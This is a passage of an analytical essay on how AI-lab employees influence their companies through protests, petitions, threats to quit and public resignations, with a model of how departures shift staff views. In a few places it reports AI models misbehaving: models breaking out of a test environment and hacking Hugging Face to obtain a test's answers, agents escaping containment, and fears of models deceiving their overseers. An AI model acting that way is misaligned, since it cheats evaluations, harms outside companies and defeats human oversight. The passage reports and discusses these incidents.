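The protest changed Google's work more than the Pentagon's, since other contractors, notably Palantir, continued work on Maven. Disputes inside Google also continued. In August, staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine for China. Two employees wrote that opposing one project at a time amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

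The pledge against weapons had no legal force and lasted six years and eight months. Google removed it in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote a post that explained the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI development. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to defence work, so a Google researcher who objected had fewer places to go, and Google had less to fear from breaking the pledge than in 2018.

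### OpenAI in November 2023

The most successful threat by AI staff was over who should run their company. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* reported that staff were threatening to quit unless the board resigned. About 95% of staff signed a petition to bring back Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*.

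Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. He still runs the company three years later. Fortune (2023) credited the threat of a brain drain with ending the dispute. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made the threat credible by guaranteeing a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave. The staff would therefore have lost little by leaving, while the board would have been running an almost empty company.

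It's less clear why so many people signed. Some were loyal to Altman or to their colleagues. Others believed that the board had endangered OpenAI's mission. Many also had a financial reason to sign, whatever they thought about AI. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Beliefs about AI were probably not decisive for most signers. OpenAI employed people who wanted AI to arrive faster and people who feared it would kill everyone, and nearly all of them signed the same petition. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed after voting to dismiss Altman. His views on AI can hardly have changed in three days, but by then he could see that the company might fall apart. The signers were also threatening to leave a nonprofit-controlled company for one of the world's largest corporations,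 an odd choice for anyone who had joined because of the nonprofit control.

OpenAI's board existed to put the mission ahead of profit, and staff overruled it by threatening to leave. This case complicates the hope that researchers will restrain AI companies, because staff can use the same threat to pursue whatever most of them want, including higher share prices.

### The petition to pace the frontier

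On 28 July 2026, employees of competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing progress across the field. Signatures rose from about 1,100 on the first day to 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026).

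The signers neither asked their employers to slow down nor threatened to leave. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted a policy expert who had talked to many of them as saying that they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Much like the twenty researchers with the unsigned letter, they reasoned that every lab might be better off if all of them slowed down, but that a lab that did so alone would lose ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same predicament.

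Signing was also unusually safe. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition from their official accounts. An engineer at either company risked little by signing, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many people would resign over the issue. Meta's staff risked more, because Mark Zuckerberg publicly objected on the same day to what he saw as doom-mongering and centralised control.

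Several of the signers had the power to act on the petition themselves. In September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' abilities. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whether or not other labs did the same. Coordinated limits on progress, he wrote, would need other companies and in some cases government support. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

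In November, the evaluator METR published its findings from inside Anthropic as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders can therefore read METR's judgement but can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

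Anthropic also began publishing figures on the pace of its AI development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Each lab would promise not to pass a given level until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned of three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, including that it doesn't reflect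 post-training.

Four months after the petition, the labs had allowed somewhat more scrutiny of themselves and were discussing how to define a limit. Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei had all signed the petition, so these steps are better evidence of what senior people at the labs believed than of pressure from the staff below them.

### OpenAI, regulation and Greg Brockman's donation

Pressure from employees is easier to see in OpenAI's politics. In 2025 a policy campaigner accused the company of trying to weaken SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier labs. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had urged the state to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed certain federal or international agreements. Brockman and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigned against candidates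 who favoured stricter AI regulation.

OpenAI employees began to object in 2026. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future, according to an employee who spoke to Transformer for *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had given staff a preview of the post.

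Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tighter safety rules.

At the end of September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future the second half of his promised $50 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). If the staff's objections were the reason, they kept $25 million from the super PAC, more than a hundred times what the seven employees had given to its opponent. But he had already given the first $25 million, and the midterm elections were only five weeks away.

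OpenAI's position on regulation changed over the same months. In August it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. That day OpenAI endorsed four California bills that, according to Nair, cover independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and biological threats.

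Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped bring about this change. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives of AI companies had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. OpenAI replied that it welcomed internal debate, but that its policies ultimately followed from what it saw in its own technology. The researchers and OpenAI both had reasons to give these accounts, since researchers like to feel influential and a company doesn't want to look controlled by its staff. OpenAI also showed the limits of its tolerance in October, when it dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

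### The Pentagon

Employees have a harder time changing a lab's policy on military work, because the government can take its business elsewhere. In February 2026, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed a joint petition, "We Will Not Be Divided", opposing the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that can kill without human oversight (Lee, 2026). If only Google's staff objected, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, as it turned to other contractors for Maven. Joint opposition leaves the Pentagon with fewer alternatives, and neither company has to fear losing the work to the other.

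Anthropic clashed with senior officials earlier in the year, then tried to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Curi reported that researchers complicated those efforts, but it isn't clear how much they changed the terms.

The idea of a "veto player", someone whose agreement is needed for a change, helps explain why researchers' threats to leave could have an effect. Belfield borrowed the idea from the political scientist George Tsebelis. Managers and officials may believe they are negotiating only with each other, then discover that the staff who have to do the work must also consent. A veto is much more useful for stopping a new contract than for starting something. Researchers can make a military deal unworkable by refusing to build the system, but they can't get a safety law passed that way.

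### Would executives have changed course anyway?

Safety incidents and politics could also explain much of what the labs did in 2026. In July, a week before the petition, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. In September, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of this incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He did not cite pressure from staff.

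On the day that OpenAI endorsed the four California bills, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) demanded a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. Curi's sources said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to support regulation. Nair argued that stricter rules favour established companies, and an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that preventing harm might be only part of OpenAI's reason for seeking them. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for the race to slow down.

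The timing partly separates these explanations. Employees confronted Lehane in May and OpenAI published its statement on 1 June, weeks before the Hugging Face incident became public, so the incident can't explain that statement. The incident could easily explain the company's support for independent audits in September. The public had also turned against Leading the Future, and Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, linked Brockman's reversal to that backlash. But Brockman announced his decision to the staff and called the dispute a distraction, which suggests that opinion inside the company mattered too.

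Incidents can also make threats from staff more effective. After a frightening accident, more researchers are ready to leave, so *p* rises. If regulation is coming anyway, supporting it costs the company less, so *D* falls. In the example of the $30 million contract, the threat from twenty researchers with large unvested grants failed because the expected loss was only $20 million. If bad publicity had already cut the contract's value to $15 million, the same threat would have succeeded. If *D* is close to zero, though, managers would make the change without any threat, and the staff would deserve little credit.

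The strongest evidence of staff influence comes from concessions that executives would not otherwise have wanted to make. Brockman's donation is the best example from 2026, because he had promised the money himself and believed in the cause. OpenAI's support for a popular safety bill is weaker evidence, because it could have had several other causes.

### Models that staff want to hold back

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of debates inside the two companies. By late November, many employees no longer believed that their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, a more expensive demand than earlier ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before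 safety.

These researchers are in some ways in a stronger position than Google's were in 2018. They are scarcer, many are richer, and Anthropic had gone public only five days before Mills's article appeared. But Google gave up a $9 million contract, whereas a lab that keeps its best model from customers could lose billions of dollars and fall behind its competitors. The staff also disagree about what they want. If one group wants to delay a release, another wants the model used only internally and a third wants to end training, a manager can agree to the delay and hope that the other two groups stay.

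Neither company has granted the larger demands. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back again even if doing so had downsides. Its spokesperson also pointed out that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the danger is that a model deceives the people who oversee it, a promise not to release it would protect customers but not the lab's own staff, who would keep using it to build the next model.

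## Resigning in public as a warning

A threat to leave puts pressure on managers, who can still prevent the departure by giving in, but a public resignation is meant for people outside the lab. Voters, lawmakers and journalists can't inspect an unreleased model, so they have to judge the danger partly by what insiders say and do.

Leaving is stronger evidence than talk because it costs something. The economist Michael Spence described the principle in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which able workers get qualifications that less able workers would find too costly to imitate. A resignation is a costly signal of the same kind if

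f < c < s

where

- *c* is what the researcher gives up by leaving, mostly pay and unvested shares;
- *s* is what leaving with a warning is worth to a researcher who believes it, including relief at no longer taking part and the hope that people will listen;
- *f* is what it is worth to someone who doesn't believe it, mainly in attention and new opportunities.

| Situation | *c* | *s* | *f* | Who resigns with a warning |
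|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job in prospect | $1 million | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | believers only |
| A new job worth $0.9 million rewards the warning | $1 million | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | believers and pretenders |
| The lab's shares have soared | $5 million | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | nobody |

If a researcher who resigns with a public warning is rewarded with a new job, outsiders can no longer tell whether the researcher believes the warning. When a lab's shares have soared, even researchers who believe such a warning stay, so silence at a very successful lab doesn't show that its staff are content. A resignation is also weaker evidence of belief when the researcher is already rich, because someone with $20 million can easily afford to lose another million to get attention.

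Confidentiality also weakens a warning, because a researcher who can't describe what she saw can offer only her conclusion. Outsiders can't tell whether she is reacting to a frightening test result or just to the general mood at the office.

### Warnings and whistleblowing

Whistleblowing doesn't depend on sacrifice in this way. In the standard definition, by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli (1985), a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses its illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. When Frances Haugen left Facebook in 2021, she took thousands of pages of internal documents, which readers could check without trusting her motives. A researcher who resigns without disclosing specific facts has to rely on people's trust.

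Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. In May the news site Vox published the terms. Within days Altman apologised and OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. His more general warning about OpenAI's attitude to risk had no such clear result. It was harder to resolve than a contract clause because nobody agreed on what would count as fixing the problem.

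### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

The resignation that drew the most attention was Jacob Coxon's, on 8 September 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o and other projects, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026, drawn by its reputation for safety, and left after four months. Most researchers who had quit with public warnings came from safety teams, but Coxon worked on pre-training, which is capability research.

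*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints Coxon's post on X. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before 2030. He thought many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but felt they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He hoped that American labs could agree to pace their work, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. He also asked researchers at other labs to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway" and to call for different conditions.

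In a TIME interview, which appears in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said he left because progress was speeding up and wasn't under control, not because of any single discovery. He regretted his part in it. He said many colleagues had agreed with him about the risks before he left, but they had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own work as safe as they could.

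Coxon disclosed no secret wrongdoing, though press reports often called him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he feared what the pressure would lead it to do later. According to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*, he described its safety work as sincere, yet he also charged that neither company was acting responsibly. These views are consistent only if racing to build superintelligence is irresponsible however carefully the staff test it, which he seems to believe.

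His sacrifice was real but hard to estimate, because nobody has published the size of his Anthropic share grant. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that he left two months before any of those shares would have vested. If the grant was $4 million, vesting evenly over four years with a six-month wait at the start, staying two more months would have given him $500,000. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he did not give up everything he had earned from AI. He also told interviewers that he might write about AI's future or work for an auditor or regulator, and Gizmodo remarked that his fame had given him more choices. Such work would probably pay much less than training models.

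### Support from people who stayed

Coxon's claims about what lab staff believed were harder to dismiss because insiders confirmed them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it act as people intend). Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Joe Benton, who has since left, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Daily Wire reported that two OpenAI safety researchers, Julie Steele and Jasmine Wang, demanded an immediate slowdown that week.

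Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Hubinger was the person responsible for the work he was describing, not a disgruntled former employee. But Hubinger endorsed only part of the accusation, agreeing that staff feared extinction while insisting that Anthropic was "trying its best".

It's also unclear whether the endorsements went against the employees' financial interest. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so employees who frightened investors would have hurt themselves. Critics argued that warnings about all-powerful AI instead advertise the product and raise the company's valuation. Coxon had this charge in mind when he pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He might still gain from a higher valuation of OpenAI, but someone trying to raise it probably wouldn't ask for a ban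 on better models.

### The response in the press and in politics

The *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive story ready before Coxon posted. The post had more than 100 million views within a day and 173 million by 25 September. Some news reports gave the first figure as 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) reports that dozens of politicians called for new safety rules. 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026) lists some from both American parties. Democratic senator Mark Kelly wrote that Washington needed to wake up. Republican senator Ted Cruz spoke of legislation on catastrophic risks, and Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. President Trump said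 he wasn't worried about extinction but feared losing the AI race.

Public concern also rose. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI gained more importance in the public's mind in one week than in the previous year. This is probably the best evidence that the resignation had a large effect, though the heads of the labs also issued warnings that week. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, thought the chief executives' calls for a slowdown had added to the surge.

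### What followed, and whether Coxon caused it

It is harder to show that lawmakers or companies did anything they would not have done otherwise. After the resignation, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Coxon may have given Sanders a larger audience and better timing, but he did not give him the idea. Sanders had been demanding a pause since August, according to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development*, and in his letter to the companies he complained of almost daily stories about their losing control of their systems.

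The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same legislation. That would be a real political change, but legislation that three senators can support within four days was probably already in preparation.

OpenAI endorsed mandatory national safety rules and four California bills on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. It is unlikely to have settled its position on four bills overnight, and its staff had been pressing it over regulation since May. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had supported binding rules in a blog post two days before the resignation. Both labs had also already paused some training while they investigated their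 models' break-ins at other companies. Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down, and Amodei soon published his essay on pacing the frontier. Coxon's post may have affected when they spoke and how strongly, but Amodei gave other reasons.

The labs also kept building. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model in late August. Investors were not deterred either. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's record listing in November raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In September, press reports had suggested a listing as early as mid-October at close to $2 trillion, but nobody has shown that the warnings caused the later date or the lower valuation.

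In late November, leading Democrats were still demanding restrictions. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, describes these latest demands as a reaction to news of staff fears about unreleased models. Coxon's resignation may have made politicians more willing to listen to such news, but by then it was one of many warnings.

### Why earlier warnings drew less attention

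Better-known people had given similar warnings before. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and had had a long, well-paid career, so he gave up little by leaving, and his warning had to rely on his authority instead of the sacrifice that makes a less famous person credible. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about a million views in 48 hours. Both view counts come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

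The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Coxon's post spread because conditions had changed, rather than the message. In Lambert (2026), *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, he compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026 the ground had dried, because OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. When *Wired* asked Coxon why his post had spread, he gave much the same explanation, calling it "a question of timing".

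Polls support this account. Lichtenberg notes that American opinion on data centres was split evenly three ways until February and March 2026, when a majority came to oppose them. By September, 64% thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. Those people worried more about electricity bills than extinction, but they were ready to hear bad news about AI companies. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, while Leike and Hinton had resigned long before.

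But Coxon's message was more specific than Sharma's. He named two companies, a danger and a date, and he had a newspaper exclusive and, within hours, the support of a serving safety leader. Sharma didn't say which company practices, if any, frightened him. He said he would study poetry, and PC Gamer mocked his letter as "vagueposting".

Receptive conditions can't fully explain the uproar over Coxon's warning, because other warnings had them too. The July petition had more than a thousand signatures and appeared a week after the Hugging Face disclosure. Pachocki published his warning two days before Coxon did. Neither caused as much uproar, although Pachocki was far more senior. One man quitting his job is a simpler story than a petition or a careful essay, and that may have mattered more than anything Coxon wrote.

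The money he gave up can't explain how the post first spread, because he wrote nothing in it about his shares. He told Axios about them the next day, when the post already had more than 115 million views. Most of those readers were reacting only to the fact that he had quit. His sacrifice mattered later, as an answer to people who accused him of marketing.

Luck probably played a part too. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. In an experiment on popularity, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people download unknown songs and divided many of these participants into eight separate groups, whose members could see what others in their group had chosen. The same songs became hits in some groups and failed in others.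 With different luck, Coxon's September 2026 post might well have gone almost unnoticed.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson's warning seems to have caused much less of a stir than Coxon's, even though he had a closer view of safety decisions and the public was paying more attention to AI than it had a month earlier. A second resignation is less surprising than the first, so each warning may reduce the attention the next one gets.

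### The backlash

Criticism began almost at once. On 10 September the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), which questioned the official account. Others attacked Coxon personally. Criticism also came from outside the right, with the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz calling his post "sanctimonious doomer posting".

Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posters called AI safety a "doomer cult" or tied it to the "woke left", while others argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack became much more common right after the resignation. Many of the loudest accounts had links to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future, the super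 PAC that Greg Brockman had funded.

Johnston sympathises with the safety side, and his method can't show how much of the criticism was organised. He picked the accounts because they were spreading the criticism, which leaves out people who had ordinary doubts and posted about them once. He also acknowledges that some prominent critics had no known ties to the industry, and that safety groups have wealthy backers and campaigns of their own.

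Trump joined the attacks, posting that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's listing.

### How much a resignation can prove

Sceptics have a good statistical argument, because people who resign in public are not a random sample of researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic together have more than 9,000 employees, so if only 1% were frightened enough to quit, that would be over 90 people. Outsiders should therefore expect an occasional dramatic resignation whether the danger is large or small, and they never hear from the thousands who saw the same models and stayed calm.

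The endorsements partly answer this, since Hubinger and Marks had not left. But people who join frontier labs may already be unusual. Lambert finds that many of them, especially at Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. A wider group of machine-learning researchers gave answers not far from Hubinger's in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Most of the researchers contacted didn't reply, though, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

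Sincere experts can also be wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ many radiologists. Lambert considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. He expects AI to speed up its own development much less than lab staff do, because people will still have to allocate resources and models remain weak at some kinds of reasoning. He grants that lab staff have forecast AI's abilities better than he has.

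Coxon's post made three claims, and the evidence for them differs. The first was that people building AI fear it could kill everyone, which his colleagues confirmed. The second was that the labs are behaving irresponsibly. His resignation shows that he believes this, but Hubinger, a colleague with similar fears, disagreed in a reply. The third was that the danger could arrive before 2030. A researcher can't establish that by resigning, and the Axios journalists who urged readers to take the warnings seriously also called them "impossible to validate".

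A column in Fortune complained, not quite fairly, that Coxon had alarmed people without telling them what to do. He had suggested agreements between labs and a temporary ban, and he told TIME that at minimum the leading companies should agree not to speed up AI's improvement of itself. But he didn't explain how anyone would enforce such an agreement, especially in China.

Publicity may also make regulation harder to pass if support for it becomes associated with one party. Trump's "hoax" post and the attacks on the "woke left" are some evidence of this. But Trump had opposed slowing down before Coxon said anything, and Cruz and Luna are both Republicans. Opponents may also have campaigned harder because they thought new rules had become more likely, in which case the backlash partly reflects the warning's success.

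## How departures change the views of those who remain

Jacob Coxon gained an audience of millions when he resigned from Anthropic, but he gave up his say in the company's internal debates. In a company of about 5,300 people, one departure makes little difference. But if people who share his worries keep leaving at a higher rate than people who don't, the staff will become less worried on average even if nobody changes their mind, an effect called selective attrition.

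### Why organisations fill up with similar people

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described the process in 1987, in an address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. His attraction-selection-attrition model, which Jackson and Chung (2008) discuss in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, has three steps. People apply to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations prefer applicants who resemble their staff, and recruits who don't fit leave. Over time the people who remain become much alike, and Schneider thought their characteristics largely determined how the organisation behaved. According to *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988), he expected a uniform organisation to respond badly to outside threats, stagnate and, unless someone intervened, eventually fail.

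The evidence for the model is mixed. Bretz and colleagues showed students, most of them close to graduation, videos about two employers, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded effort for the common good. Each student then accepted an offer from one of the employers. Of the 14 psychological needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between the two groups of students. *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) examined whether, among 87 managers of a bookshop chain, long-serving managers had more similar personalities than newer ones. The long-serving managers were more alike on three of the four scales, but by margins small enough to be due to chance. They were less alike on the fourth scale, extraversion.

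*Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no link between personality similarity and who left. But more recent research, which the Fox School of Business summarises in *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, found that organisations grow more uniform over time.

These studies are about personality, and few people resign because they are more outgoing than their colleagues. Some researchers do resign over a lab's attitude to risk, so departures may change the mix of beliefs at a lab more than the mix of personalities at a bookshop. Jackson and Chung also cite a study of teams in which visible differences, such as sex, mattered most at first, and differences in attitude mattered more after people had worked together for a while. A lab could therefore hire people with very different views of AI and lose some of them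 only after a year or two of disagreement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had a similar idea about groups that suffer a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes its name from a method physicists use to cool trapped atoms. The fastest atoms escape with more than their share of the energy, so the rest become colder. Yudkowsky argued that a cult's most sceptical members likewise leave first. Fanatics then argue with slightly milder fanatics, and the group's middle position moves towards fanaticism. He advised groups to be slow to expel dissenters, because once the oddest member has gone, someone less odd becomes the new outlier.

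One of his examples is now in doubt. It came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a group that expected flying saucers to rescue them and supposedly believed more strongly when none came. In 2025 Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the group soon fell apart. But the effect of unequal leaving rates follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on what happened to that group.

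### A lab of 1,000 people

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 300 of them safety-minded. Each year 30% of the safety-minded and 10% of the others leave, and 15% of the people who replace them are safety-minded. In the first year 90 safety-minded people and 70 others go. Of the 160 replacements, 24 are safety-minded, so the lab ends the year with 234 safety-minded staff, or 23.4%. After two years the share is 18.6%, and after five about 11%. It stops falling when the lab recruits as many safety-minded people as it loses, which happens at

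s / (1 − s) = h / (1 − h) × b / a

where

- *s* is the safety-minded share of the staff in the long run;
- *h* is the safety-minded share of recruits;
- *a* is the yearly leaving rate of safety-minded staff;
- *b* is the yearly leaving rate of everyone else.

With the numbers above, *s* is about 5.6%. The starting share doesn't appear in the formula, so a lab that began with 60% safety-minded staff would eventually reach the same share.

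Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Assumptions | After 1 year | After 2 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 23.4% | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Everyone leaves at the same rate, 16% | 27.6% | 25.6% | 15.0% |
| 30% of recruits are safety-minded | 25.8% | 22.6% | 12.5% |
| The lab doubles in size every year | 19.2% | 15.3% | 13.0% |
| The lab doubles, and 30% of recruits are safety-minded | 27.9% | 27.1% | 26.6% |

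At a lab of constant size, closing the gap in leaving rates protects the safety-minded share slightly better than doubling the proportion of safety-minded recruits does. At a lab that doubles every year, hiring matters much more because recruits far outnumber leavers. Equal leaving rates would raise the long-run safety-minded share only from 13% to 15%, while doubling the proportion of safety-minded recruits would raise it to almost 27%.

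Zeki's estimates of growth in research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are close to or above that pace, so the views of new recruits probably affect the balance of opinion at both companies more than resignations do. As a company grows, the safety-minded share of its staff can fall even while the number of safety-minded staff rises. In the fourth row of the table, the share halves in two years, but the number doubles from 300 to about 610.

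The effect of a smaller share of safety-minded staff depends on how the lab makes decisions. Suppose five randomly chosen employees review each new model before release. When 30% of the staff are safety-minded, there is an 83% chance that at least one reviewer is, but only a 16% chance that most of them are. When the share is 5.6%, those chances fall to 25% and about 0.2%. The smaller share therefore matters more if one objection is enough to delay a release than if the majority decides, because safety-minded reviewers would usually have been outvoted even at 30%.

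The example leaves out persuasion. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) discusses group polarisation, the tendency of people who talk mainly to others with similar views to become more extreme. A lab whose worried staff have left may therefore grow more confident than the arithmetic predicts. An event such as a frightening accident can push opinion the other way by worrying people who have worked there contentedly for years.

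### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

OpenAI provides the best-documented case. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

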